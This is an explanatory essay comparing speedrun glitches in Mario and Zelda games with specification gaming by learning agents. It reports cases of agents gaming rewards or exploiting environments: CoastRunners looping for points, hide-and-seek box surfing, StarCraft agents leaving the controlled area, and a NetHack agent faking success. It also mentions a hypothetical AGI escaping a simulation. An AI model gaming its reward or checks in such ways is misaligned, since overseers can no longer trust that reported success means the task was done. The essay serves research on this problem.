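# Speedrunning glitches as an analogy for specification gaming in AI

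## How do speedrunners use glitches to finish a game?

Speedrunners try to finish video games as fast as they can, and many of their fastest routes depend on bugs. AI researchers and commentators have compared these routes with the behaviour of some learning programs, which reach a high score by exploiting a bug in a game or simulator without doing the intended task. The usual example is a reinforcement learning (RL) agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions most increase a number called the reward. The specification is everything that defines the agent's task in practice, including the reward and the training environment. Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means satisfying the literal specification without achieving the outcome its designer intended. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what speedrunners do when they use a bug,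 which they have documented in unusual detail.

### Speedruns and their categories

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game, or part of one, as fast as possible under stated rules. Runs are divided into categories, each with its own rules and leaderboard. The any% category requires only that the player reach the ending, and it usually allows glitches, which are bugs that a player can trigger and use. A 100% run requires full completion, which may mean collecting every item or meeting some other standard. In a glitchless run, the player must get through the game largely as its developers intended, though runners dispute which tricks a category should allow.

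Finishing times vary greatly by category. In May 2020, the 100% record for *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a Nintendo adventure game from 1998, was 3 hours 43 minutes. By then, runners who only had to reach the ending had finished it in under 13 minutes.

A tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) is a run whose inputs a player composes frame by frame in an emulator, which is software that imitates a console, and then replays. A frame is one of the still pictures that make up the moving image, typically 30 or 60 a second. The player can go back and retry any moment, so reflexes do not matter, and a TAS therefore does not compete with live runs. Some of its inputs are impossible on a standard controller, such as pressing left and right together on the original Nintendo Entertainment System. The finished run is a list of button presses, which people can often play back on a real console by feeding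 them into the controller ports.

### The MIPS clip in *Super Mario 64*

A clip is a glitch that moves the character through a wall, door or floor that should be solid. The best-known clip in *Super Mario 64* (1996) uses a rabbit to get Mario through a door in the castle basement. Certain doors in the castle open only when Mario has collected enough stars, and this one needs 30. It leads to the level Dire, Dire Docks and the second stage in which Mario fights the villain, Bowser.

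MIPS is a yellow rabbit who appears in the basement once Mario has 15 stars. Catching him earns Mario a star, as Ukikipedia's *MIPS* explains, but speedrunners had another use for him that required getting him to the 30-star door. This was awkward because Mario cannot open a door while carrying him. A guide on TASVideos, the site that archives tool-assisted runs, describes a workaround in which a glitch merges MIPS with an ordinary door. He is then on both sides of the door at once, so Mario can pick him up from the other side.

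Mario can get past the 30-star door by standing with his back to it and putting down MIPS, the rabbit he is carrying. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. While Mario holds MIPS, the game checks that he is within bounds. The model of Mario holding the rabbit is bigger than his normal model, so when he lets go, the game moves him a few pixels backwards to make up the difference. It does not check his position again after that move, so if the door is directly behind him, he ends up in the space beyond it.

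Software engineers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program tests a condition, the situation changes, and the program then acts on the outdated result. *Super Mario 64* has others. When Mario comes near a character called Koopa the Quick, the game triggers a race to a flagpole. If Mario is in the air at that moment, the timer starts only when he lands. A player who shoots Mario from cannon to cannon, so that he first touches the ground at the flagpole, wins in zero seconds.

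The MIPS clip reduced the number of stars needed in an any% run from 70, the number the game requires before the final fight, to 16. Later discoveries reduced it to one and then to none (TASVideos, 2026). One glitch that can get Mario through a star door is the backwards long jump, in which he jumps backwards repeatedly against a staircase or slope. Each jump adds roughly half of his current speed, and the programmers put no reasonable limit on speed in that direction. The MIPS clip is now obsolete for the fastest runs, but runners still use it in 16 Star, a category they keep for its own sake.

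### The Ganondoor wrong warp in *Ocarina of Time*

A wrong warp is a glitch that makes the game load a place other than the intended one. The most famous one in *Ocarina of Time* takes Link, the hero, from the first dungeon to the last. Runners call it Ganondoor, and it relies on simple arithmetic.

*Wrong Warp Explained*, a page on the speedrunning site ZeldaSpeedRuns, starts with the entrance table, a list of 1,556 records that each give an area to load and a position in which to place Link. An ordinary entrance takes up at least four consecutive records, one for each combination of child or adult Link and day or night. If the area has cutscenes (short filmed sequences) that play on arrival, extra records for them follow the first four at its main entrance.

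The game does not store the number of the final record. It stores a base index, which is the number of the first record for an entrance, and sometimes a cutscene number as well. When it has a cutscene number, it works out the final record like this:

final record = base index + 4 + cutscene number

Adding 4 skips the ordinary records. When Link defeats the boss of the first dungeon, inside the Deku Tree, and steps into the blue warp that carries him out, the warp sets a base index of 0x00EE and calls for cutscene 1. (The prefix 0x marks a number written in hexadecimal, or base 16.) The sum is 0x00EE + 4 + 1 = 0x00F3, the index of a record for Kokiri Forest, the village outside. Link arrives there and the right cutscene plays.

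The boss room also has a working door back into the dungeon. Link cannot normally use it during the warp, because the warp locks him in place while a timer counts up. A runner first performs another glitch, Ocarina Items, that leaves Link under the player's control. When the timer reaches a certain value, the warp writes the base index and the cutscene number into memory. If Link opens the door on the right frame, the door writes its own base index, 0x0252, over the one from the warp. The door leaves the cutscene number alone, so the game still has a 1 left over from the warp and does the same sum with it:

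0x0252 + 4 + 1 = 0x0257

That record comes after the ones that belong to the entrance Link was using. In ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Entrance Table*, the entrance from the boss room back into the Deku Tree has only four records, 0x0252 to 0x0255. The records from 0x0256 onwards belong to the inside of the collapsing tower, the escape sequence just before the final battle. So Link opens a door in the first dungeon and comes out near the end of the game.

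Those places happen to be next to each other in a list, but neither the story nor the map connects them. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Wrong Warp* describes the same trick in Dodongo's Cavern, where the boss-room door sends Link to a house in Kokiri Forest, which doesn't help a speedrunner. Only four of the game's blue warps can produce a wrong warp, because only those four set a cutscene number, and they do so only if Link has not yet obtained the dungeon's stone or medallion.

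After the warp, the game still tries to play a cutscene, but the tower has none of the kind it needs. A pointer, which is a stored memory address, still leads to where the previous cutscene was. Depending on what is in that memory now, the game may carry on normally, replay the old cutscene, get stuck or crash, so runners have to plan which cutscene they watch last before the warp. Other leftover data can help them. For example, knocking down a particular ladder in the Deku Tree sets a temporary marker in memory, and after the warp that same marker marks a gate in the tower as open.

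In 2012 the American runner Zfg, then known as ZeldaFreakGlitcha, became the first to set a record with Ganondoor. He finished in 34:59, almost 12 minutes faster than the previous record, and other runners soon improved on the route.

### The credits warp in *Super Mario World*

After using Ganondoor, the player still has to descend a tower and beat the final boss. The credits warp in *Super Mario World* (1990) skips straight from an early level to the ending. The player arranges objects in the level so that their positions, which the console stores in memory as numbers, form an instruction to start the ending. A glitch then makes the console run those numbers as program code.

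Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) describes the version that SethBling performed on an original console in January 2015. Another player, Jeffw356, had already found the method on an emulator. The game keeps a table of the horizontal positions of its moving objects, which are called sprites. SethBling first moved certain sprites to exact places so that the table held the values he needed.

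Then he had to get the console to treat the table as code, so he used Yoshi, the dinosaur that Mario rides. Yoshi can eat coins and power-ups. If Mario jumps off and collects a coin just as Yoshi starts to eat it, the game records an empty sprite slot as the thing in Yoshi's mouth. When an enemy called a Chargin' Chuck then appears on screen, the game puts it in that slot, so the Chuck counts as being in Yoshi's mouth.

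The programmers had given the Chuck a marker that classes it as a power-up. This was harmless because a second marker prevents Yoshi from eating the Chuck. But the swap bypasses the second marker, and the game looks up a power-up effect that doesn't exist. It jumps to a part of memory with no normal game instructions, and the processor ends up running the position table, whose values send it to the credits.

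A sprite's position can act as an instruction because the game stores both as bytes, which are small numbers in memory. The TAS author Masterjun describes an example on TASVideos. His run used a different trigger, an unused sprite whose missing code sends the processor into the memory for drawing sprites. He wanted the processor to jump from there to address 4218, where the console stores the buttons the player is pressing. The three bytes for that jump are 4C, 18 and 42, with the two halves of the address in reverse order. The game stores a sprite's horizontal position, vertical position and picture number next to one another, and a blue switch in the level, the P-Switch, happens to use picture 42. When the switch is at horizontal position 4C and vertical position 18, those three bytes form the jump instruction. After the jump, the processor runs the button inputs from the controllers as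 its program.

SethBling's first run on the console took 5 minutes 59.6 seconds. He later finished in under 55 seconds with a newer variation, according to Kotaku's *People Can Now Beat Super Mario World In Less Than A Minute*. Forward and colleagues discuss a 45-second run in which he used jumps and thrown shells to place sprites to the exact pixel. This left a pointer to the credits routine in memory, and he then made the game jump to it without having completed a level. Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun (2019), in *SNES Super Mario World "game end glitch" in 00:41.68*, got a tool-assisted version down to less than 42 seconds, eight frames faster than the previous one.

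### What kinds of bug are these?

Forward and colleagues asked whether glitches like these are the same as the bugs in other software. They took 237 glitches from the Super Mario Wiki, a fan-made reference site, covering *Super Mario Bros.*, *Super Mario Bros. 3*, *Super Mario World* and *Super Mario 64*. They started from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of programming faults that lead to bugs. One author assigned codes to the glitches in the three older games, and another did the same for *Super Mario 64*. A third merged the results, which the whole group then revised until everyone agreed. They sorted the resulting 32 codes into the broader groups of an older scheme called the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms.

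In *Super Mario Bros.*, a glitch lets Mario jump off a wall. In every frame, the game moves Mario first, then pushes him back out if he has entered a wall. His foot can therefore be briefly inside the wall and on top of one of its bricks. If the player presses jump at that instant, the game detects a surface under him and lets him jump. The paper codes the cause of this glitch as two steps happening in the wrong order.

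They attributed 107 of the 237 glitches, or 45%, to errors of time and state, which are mistakes about when things happen or what the game still has stored. The MIPS clip is one example. *Ocarina of Time* was not in the study, but a cutscene number that remains stored after the warp that set it has ended seems to belong in the same group. They attributed another 19% to poor handling of exceptional situations and 18% to faults in handling input and numbers, including the memory errors familiar from computer security.

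The 45% depends a good deal on *Super Mario 64*, which supplied nearly half the sample. Errors of time and state made up 54% of its glitches, compared with 28% in *Super Mario Bros.* Without *Super Mario 64*, the overall share falls to 37%. The paper suggests that simpler mistakes became rarer as Nintendo's programmers gained experience and better tools, while larger games gave them more state to track.

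About a quarter of the glitches fitted nothing in the CWE, and for these the authors added seven weaknesses of their own:

| New weakness | What goes wrong | Example | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad boundary definition | The edges of an object or area are in the wrong place | Mario jumps from a boundary wall onto a castle roof he should not be able to reach | 20 |
| Correct but surprising behaviour | The game follows its rules, with an odd result | Mario can earn unlimited coins by destroying Bowser's fire | 14 |
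| Entity limit | The game has no room left for another object | A piranha plant is invisible | 9 |
| Incorrectly shared behaviour | Two different objects behave alike | A flying bullet acts as a lift | 5 |
| State exit too early | One state ends before the next is ready | Mario hops on and straight off a shell, and the level's music restarts | 5 |
| Improper correction of illegal state | A repair causes a new error | The game pushes Mario out of one wall and through another | 3 |
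| Failure to recheck a condition | The game does not repeat a test when it should | A growing vine stops when it scrolls off the screen | 2 |

Some of these probably exist outside games under other names. The paper compares the surprising-but-correct group to usability problems and suggests that bad boundaries are the most specific to games, since most software has no character moving around a space.

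The percentages are less reliable than they look. The authors inferred the cause of each glitch from how it appears in play and their own knowledge of programming, without reading source code or inspecting the consoles' memory. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the older games but none of those in *Super Mario 64*, which they admit they lacked the skill to perform, so they relied on other people's demonstrations. This includes the MIPS clip, which therefore still lacks an expert check of what the game does. The sample also consists of glitches that fans thought worth recording, and quite a few of them, like the restarting music, would save a runner no time.

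### Permitted inputs and working code

In the MIPS clip, Ganondoor and the credits warp, the player changes the game only by pressing buttons. A cheat device such as the GameShark can also put things on the screen that normal play never shows, but it does so by altering the game from outside. The credits warp is the most borderline of the three glitches. For his run of under 55 seconds, SethBling plugged in four controllers through two adapters and left certain buttons held down, which is an unusual way to play *Super Mario World*. But these were ordinary accessories for the console, and they sent it only button presses.

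The program also runs exactly as its code specifies. When the game shifts Mario without a second check, it does so because the code doesn't include one. The addition that takes Link to the tower is correct. The credits warp is less straightforward, because the processor runs bytes that no programmer wrote as instructions. But the game's own code sends the processor to those bytes, and the processor then executes them correctly.

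A glitch in the code happens again whenever the player gets the game into the same state and gives it the same input, so runners can learn it, build a route around it and race each other on it. By contrast, a *Super Mario 64* runner once got through a level thanks to a real malfunction, which people believe was caused by a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the console's memory. Pressing the same buttons again would not reproduce it.

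## How do learning systems exploit bugs in games and simulators?

If a glitch works every time a player repeats the same inputs, a program can learn it too. When using a bug earns a reinforcement learning agent more reward, the agent learns to use it, because nothing in training marks the bug as a mistake.

### Krakovna's list of examples

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gathered cases like this in a public spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*. She acknowledged that the category is somewhat vague, but limited the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Many entries come from evolutionary algorithms instead of RL. These algorithms generate many candidate programs or designs, keep the ones that score best and vary them.

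*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports that the list had around 60 examples by April 2020. A copy from April 2024 has 62. An adapted version from September 2025, headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, including some about language models.

About ten of the 62 entries on the list involve a bug in a video game or a simulated one. An agent playing *Sonic the Hedgehog* slipped through the walls of a level to get further right, which raised its score. A program that was about to lose a hockey game used a bug to make an opposing player vanish, which forced a draw. In one strategy game, programs that lost were more likely to be deleted, and several evolved ways to crash the game. Other entries involve games but no bug, such as the program that paused *Tetris* forever to avoid losing. The list contains only what people thought worth submitting, so it can't show how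 common such behavior is.

A journalist made the connection to speedrunning in 2018, in Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*. Neither the list nor the 2020 article mentions speedrunning. One entry concerns *Q\*bert*, an arcade game about hopping between blocks. An evolved program found a bug that kept the game from advancing to the second level while the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. Kotaku pointed out that players had reproduced the same glitch in tool-assisted speedruns.

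Krakovna has come close to this analogy once, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), written with three colleagues. The paper cites work by Masterjun, who makes tool-assisted speedruns, on running code from inside a Super Mario game. It uses this as an example of a bug that a capable agent might exploit to raise its score directly, but does not compare the agent to a speedrunner.

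### The failure of abstraction

Krakovna and colleagues argue against treating these cases as programming mistakes to fix and forget. They discuss a simulated robot that should have learned to walk, but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. According to the list, it did this by pushing one leg inside the other, which a speedrunner would call a clip. Real robots can't push one leg inside the other, so the example may seem to have little bearing on them.

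They argue that the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction, and that the bug is only the form it took in this case. The designer had a simplified picture of the task, in which legs are solid and a robot that moves forward must be walking. The simulator did not match that picture, and the agent exploited the difference. The designers of a real traffic system might likewise assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a clever enough agent might find one. Designers seldom make such assumptions deliberately. More often, the detail never occurred to them.

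Krakovna also posted *Specification gaming* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked why this would matter if the reward perfectly captured the human idea of the task. Krakovna replied that someone would still have to implement that reward, and that the implementation would rest on assumptions about the environment that could be wrong.

The traffic system is hypothetical, but a real case occurred without a simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour that Krakovna co-wrote, retells an experiment from 2002. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical circuit as an oscillator, which should produce a steady, repeating signal. The resulting circuit worked as a radio instead, amplifying signals from nearby computers that looked steady over the two milliseconds that the scoring method sampled.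 No part of the circuit had malfunctioned. The score depended only on the output, regardless of where the signal came from.

This seems to me the strongest evidence for the argument, and it also fits the MIPS clip. A level designer thinks of a star door as solid, but the program has only a series of checks on Mario's position, and one of them is missing.

### CoastRunners and the wrong kind of points

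Dharna and colleagues divide specification gaming into two overlapping kinds. In a reward exploit, flawed scoring lets the agent earn points for something the designers did not want, even though the game is working normally. In an environment exploit, a bug or missing constraint lets the agent earn the reward in an unintended way, though the reward itself may be sensible. Designers usually stop a reward exploit by changing what earns reward, and an environment exploit by changing the game or simulator.

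OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known reward exploit, by an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

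CoastRunners had no glitch. The targets reappeared and gave points as intended. An example with invented numbers shows why circling can score higher than finishing. Suppose that an attempt lasts up to 300 seconds but ends early if the boat finishes the course, which takes 100 seconds and has 20 targets worth 10 points each. In the lagoon, the boat can hit three targets on each 10-second lap, for 30 points a lap. Ignoring the time it takes to reach the lagoon, circling for the full 300 seconds earns 900 points, while finishing the course earns at most 200.

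| What the boat does | Points | Points with a 500-point bonus for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the finish | 200 | 700 |
| Circles for all 300 seconds | 900 | 900 |
| Circles for 200 seconds, then finishes | 800 | 1,300 |

If there is no bonus for finishing, the boat does best by never finishing. Adding a bonus changes its best strategy to circling for 200 seconds and then racing to the line at the last moment. Counting each target only once would work better, because it would reduce the total value of circling to 30 points.

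*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, has a simpler version of the same problem. A boat gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction the arrow points. It can earn as much by going back and forth over one tile as by sailing around the track.

A game's layout matters as well as its scoring. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the CoastRunners agent would have learned to circle without a lagoon on the track. This is one reason they call the boundary between their two categories fuzzy.

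### Four environment exploits

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes, ramps and walls. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Both teams then began to exploit the simulator's physics.

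The seekers learned to bring a box to a ramp that was locked in place, use the ramp to get on top of the box, and ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent holding on to the box beneath it could move both. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall and out of the arena, so the seekers could no longer use it.

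Dharna and colleagues do not report a fix for either trick, but they do report one for an earlier problem. The arena originally had no edge, and the hiders ran away forever, holding a wall behind them as cover. The researchers enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. Since they changed both the environment and the reward, this case could belong in either category.

Samvelyan and colleagues built a set of small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, in which a separate agent controls each soldier. In early experiments, they gave no points for intermediate steps. Reward went up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took over and fought quite competently for them.

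The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in. If they had instead penalised agents for leaving, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the same behaviour as a reward exploit. Because the category depends partly on which repair someone chose, the division works better as a guide to where the fault probably lies than as a strict classification.

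Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks on recordings of play from a version of the shooting game *Doom* to predict what would happen next. They then trained an agent to play inside those predictions instead of the game itself, which takes much less computation than running some simulators. They rewarded the agent for its score in the predicted game.

In this imagined *Doom*, monsters are supposed to shoot fireballs at the player. The agent found ways of moving that stopped them from firing and could even put out a fireball that had begun to form. These movements took the agent into situations unlike those in the training data, where the networks predicted badly. A strategy that relies on them looks good in the imagined game but fails in the real one, where the trick doesn't exist. Dharna and colleagues describe no fix for this problem.

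A rough equivalent in speedrunning would be a tool-assisted run that depends on a flaw in an emulator, so the same button presses would fail on a real console.

**The wall with no collision mesh.** Of the four examples, this one is closest to a clip. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) tried out RL agents as game testers at the publisher Electronic Arts. They left one wall in a test level without a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. The agent gained reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. It controlled its character much as a player would with a gamepad.

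Bergdahl and colleagues planted a fault in a game level, a wall that characters could walk through, and wanted a reinforcement learning (RL) agent to find it. A standard automated tester, which follows a map of walkable routes, went around the wall because its map had no route through it. The RL agent wandered over the whole level at first, but by the end of training it walked straight through the wall.

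Electronic Arts has since used agents to find faults that were not deliberately planted. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score goals in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. In a single experiment, the agents found six ways to exploit the computer-controlled goalkeeper, similar to those that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. These exploits resemble a speedrunner's clip less than the missing mesh does, because they relied on weaknesses in the goalkeeper's behavior.

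### Matching the parts

The two activities have the same basic parts, although they do not match perfectly:

| Speedrun | Learning system | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The game | The environment | An environment may be a set of learned predictions, as with *Doom* |
| The category's rules | The specification | The specification also includes the environment and the reward |
| The timer | The reward | An agent may earn reward throughout, even if it never finishes |
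| Controller inputs | The agent's actions | Designers decide which actions the agent has |

The difference between a timer and a reward matters most in the comparison with CoastRunners. An any% run is like a task in which the player loses one point for every second until the ending. A 12-minute run scores −720 and an hour-long run scores −3,600. A player who circles in a lagoon forever keeps losing points, and a time counts only if the run reaches the ending, so an any% runner has no reason to do what the CoastRunners agent did.

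The timer doesn't restrict the route, so speedrunners can use glitches. In the MIPS clip, Mario gets past a door that should have stopped him, and the player goes on to finish the game. The agent in the Electronic Arts test also reaches its goal, by going through a wall that should have been solid. In both cases, the goal is the one specified by the rules or the reward, and the fault is in the barrier. In CoastRunners, the barriers all work and the fault is in the reward, so the agent never finishes the race.

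An any% run resembles an environment exploit much more closely than it resembles CoastRunners, the field's most famous example. Players who chase points, such as someone who keeps destroying Bowser's fire to collect unlimited coins, are a closer match to CoastRunners. The *Q\*bert* program falls somewhere in between, because it used a real bug, as a speedrunner might, but did so to pile up points on a level it never left.

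The comparison also holds for bugs that lead nowhere useful, like the wrong warp from Dodongo's Cavern. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested AI models in games with planted bugs. Some logic bugs clearly helped the models win more often. Others were harder to turn into a win, or the models did not seem to understand how to win with them.

### The credits warp as a borderline case

The credits warp is harder to classify because it makes the ending play without the player completing the levels that normally come before it. If the goal of an any% run is to make the credits appear, the player has achieved that goal through a bug in the game, and the warp is like an environment exploit. But if the credits are only a sign that someone has completed the game, the player has produced the sign without completing the game, which is closer to a reward exploit.

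Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played *NetHack*, an old dungeon game, with the task of finding a character called the Oracle several levels down. It succeeded in 40% of its attempts, which surprised the researchers. The agent had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. This made its character hallucinate, so the monsters on the screen kept changing appearance. Eventually, a monster next to it often looked like the Oracle, and this counted as success because the reward function checked only for the Oracle's picture.

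Another agent was meant to learn to craft tools in *Minecraft*. It learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory quickly enough that the item appeared there without being crafted. The reward function counted the item, but the agent could not use it. Without a working crafting table, it could not go on to make a wooden pickaxe.

In *Minecraft*, the false item held the agent back because the next step needed a real one. In an any% run of a Mario game, the timer stops at the ending and no further step follows, so skipping most of the game carries no time penalty.

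## Do people and learning systems find exploits in the same way?

Two exploits can look alike on screen but come from very different searches. The difference matters especially for a use of the analogy that Jay Bailey proposed on the forum LessWrong. Bailey suggested that convoluted speedrun glitches could give people a feel for strong optimization, a search that pushes hard for the best result by any route that works. The glitches would show what to expect from a fairly weak artificial general intelligence (AGI), about as capable as a person or a group of clever people working together.

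Bailey had in mind sceptics who understand the idea of AGI but underestimate the difference between bug-free and secure software. Bug-free software, in this sense, works in normal use, while secure software also works when somebody deliberately pushes it towards the narrow set of states in which it might fail. The 30-star door in *Super Mario 64* is bug-free but not secure, because players can bypass it with the MIPS clip.

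One commenter found the glitches amusing but objected that they relied on knowledge from outside the game. Speedrunners can study the console's memory, which Mario can't do. The commenter argued that an AGI in the real world would be in Mario's position, unless the world is a simulation and the AGI gets out of it. Another commenter replied that evolutionary and deep reinforcement learning methods are famous for finding glitches from inside the game, and can do so "model-free", without any model of how the game works.

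The reply is right about many of the cases on Krakovna's list. The *Q\*bert* program never saw the game's code, and the circuit that evolved into a radio did not evolve in a simulation. The same commenter's other example, chess endgame databases, is weaker because programs build them by working backwards from final positions using the full rules of chess. These programs therefore have a model of the game, and the strange moves they find are all legal.

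But Bailey may have wanted to show people a different kind of exploit from those that blind search has found. One of the two videos Bailey recommended is a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario 64* that uses as few presses of the jump button as possible. The other shows a glitch that players made more reliable by accounting for the hardware. Players needed a great deal of outside knowledge for both.

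### What an expert has to unlearn

Knowledge can also get in the way of finding exploits, according to the essayist Gwern in *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*. A player sees walls, speed limits and levels in a fixed order, but the console has only bits in memory, and a wall is something the code usually treats as solid. To get through, a speedrunner has to "unsee" the wall and work out what the bits allow. People who know the game better as its designers presented it have more to unsee.

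An evolutionary algorithm doesn't start out assuming that a wall in a game is solid. It does badly at first because it lacks the designers' account of how the game works, but it also can't be misled where that account is wrong. Gwern compares this to the bias-variance tradeoff in statistics. A method with strong assumptions learns quickly from little data but stays wrong wherever the assumptions are wrong. Weaker assumptions require much more data but allow a method to learn things that strong ones would rule out.

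The wall without a collision mesh is a good example because only the tester with a map went around it. Speedrunners fit the argument less well because, although they no longer trust the designers' map, they have made a second one of entrance tables, memory addresses and collision checks. A player could trigger Ganondoor by accident, but without the second map they would not know why Link was in the tower or which other doors were worth trying.

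Speedrunners use blind search too. In *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics*, Gwern mentions a tool-assisted run of *Breakout*, the game of knocking out bricks with a ball. Its makers built a simplified simulation and tried every possible action in a level, which took six years of processor time. Other runners play the same game thousands of times and hope for luck.

The same essay claims that a glitch in one game teaches a player very little about the next. Integer overflow, in which a number gets too big for its place in memory and wraps around, may well occur in the next game too, but in a different place and perhaps with no use to the player. Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *We Call This Controller Skip*, observing that glitch hunters try tricks that worked in other games, since games often share engines. Both could be true, because a player who knows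 an old glitch has an idea of what to try but still has to find the exact inputs. An RL agent that starts training from scratch on each game has no earlier glitches to draw on.

### The Barrier Skip and the A button

Security researchers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program large amounts of random input. Forward and colleagues write that glitch hunters don't typically do this. Glitch hunters reverse-engineer the game, try to recreate odd behavior described in isolated reports, and sometimes repeat an action over and over to see if it goes wrong.

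*The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* shows how long speedrunners are willing to keep trying. Early on, Link visits a sunken kingdom to collect a sword. A bridge there leads towards the end of the game, but a very tall magical barrier blocks it. If Link gets into the space behind the barrier, the game knocks him back out. Runners had theories about how to get past it and knew how much of the game they could then skip.

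Speedrunners had been trying to get Link past the barrier for about five years when Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible* reported a success in August 2016. There was a bounty of at least $800, and there had been many fake videos. When a runner, Girtana1, posted a recording that showed Link on the far side but not the crossing itself, other runners were so sceptical that Girtana1 took it down. LinkOscuro then got through in the game's high-definition remake, using a newly discovered glitch that builds up enormous speed.

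Nobody understood how the glitch had worked. Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning* reports that Girtana1 got through the barrier again the following year while running software that recorded the controller inputs. Other runners used the recording to work out a fairly consistent method, in which Link lines up with a nearby wall and slides into the barrier at high speed.

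The original GameCube version lacks the speed glitch, so its runners had to find another way. Kotaku Australia reports that they used a new trick that gives Link unlimited arrows. If he fires enough of them inside the castle, the game starts removing other objects to free up memory, and the barrier is gone when he goes outside, where the arrows are still present. Zelda Dungeon credits several runners with the discovery.

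The work of pannenkoek2012 (Scott Buchanan) depends even more on understanding the code. He tries to finish *Super Mario 64* with as few presses of the A button as possible, although A makes Mario jump and a normal playthrough needs thousands of jumps. Time hardly matters in these challenge runs. When he started in 2013, collecting all 120 stars took more than 200 presses. By November 2026, it took 11.

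In 2016 Buchanan explained how to collect one particular star in "half" a press, by entering the level with the button already held down. The method relies on an integer overflow. The game's collision checks store Mario's position in a smaller number format than the rest of the game does. Far outside the level, that number wraps around, and the game detects invisible floors. Mario has to be moving extremely fast to land on them, so most of the 14.8-hour attempt was spent building up speed. In 2023 Buchanan and two other players collected the star with no presses, using a glitch that one of them had documented about a week earlier.

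Buchanan also offered $1,000 to anyone who could recreate the leap now often attributed to a cosmic ray. Nobody has claimed the money, but people tested a theory about the cause by changing one bit in the game's memory, which reproduced the effect. An RL agent that made the same leap by chance might become slightly more likely to repeat the actions it had just taken, even if they had nothing to do with the leap.

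### Why an agent needs reward along the way

An untrained RL agent acts more or less at random, and if no attempt earns any reward, it has nothing to learn from. Players looking for the Barrier Skip had a similar problem for five years, with a bounty that paid only for success, but they could still form theories and rule them out.

Suppose a glitch needs ten exact inputs in a row, and there are six choices for each. The number of possible sequences is

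6 × 6 × … × 6 (ten times) = 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176

or about 60 million. If only one of them works and nothing else earns reward, an agent choosing at random will succeed about once in 60 million attempts. At 60 inputs a second, trying every sequence once would take 117 days. Researchers can run many copies of a game faster than normal, so that is still possible. With 20 inputs, it would take almost 40 million years.

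Now suppose the agent gets a point for each correct input and can retry one input at a time. It needs at most six tries for each of the ten inputs, or 60 in total.

Random search can work when a trick is short and leaves room for error. Cook and colleagues tested it on PICO-8, a make-believe console with six buttons, using a training version of the platform game *Celeste*. They looked for the spike jump, which works because spikes kill the character only if it is moving towards them. The character can jump up through the spikes from below, touch the floor to recharge its mid-air dash, and jump again. They started each attempt at the right spot, generated random files of button presses with an input on every fifth frame, and scored the results. The program rediscovered the jump after a short series of runs.

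Cook and colleagues distinguish rediscovering a trick from glitch hunting. To find a new way across, they would have to rule out the spike jump, which is hard because a player can time it in many different ways. They suggest accepting only faster routes, or using levels that nobody knows how to beat.

The missing wall in the Electronic Arts test was easy to find for similar reasons. The agent earned reward for every step towards its goal, which already drew it towards the wall. It could walk through at many points and didn't need exact timing. Once it had gone through by chance, its reward kept rising.

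The credits warp, by contrast, requires putting objects in exact positions, which looks like wasting time until the ending plays. An agent rewarded for moving right would earn less if it stopped to arrange them, and the game may crash if one position is wrong. A designer could give points for each correct position, but would first have to know how the credits warp works. Trained agents should therefore find missing walls long before they find anything like a credits warp.

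Many research set-ups also make glitches harder to perform. Cook and colleagues give the example of a Mario competition in which each program chose a move 25 times a second. The original *Super Mario Bros.* runs at almost 60 frames a second, so a program limited to that rate couldn't perform a trick that depended on a single frame. Other researchers give agents a simplified list of legal moves, which may leave out the inputs needed for a glitch.

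*Speedrun ruiner research idea*, a forum post, proposes a tool that would not depend on how people or agents search for glitches. It would monitor any game's memory for signs of a glitch, such as a sudden change of position, and block it. The post argues that a tool that could stop speedrunners in general would probably also help with RL agents, and puts the chance of building one at 25%. If agents mostly find simpler bugs, speedrunners would be the harder test, but a tool that looked for sudden movements might miss an agent walking through a wall at normal speed.

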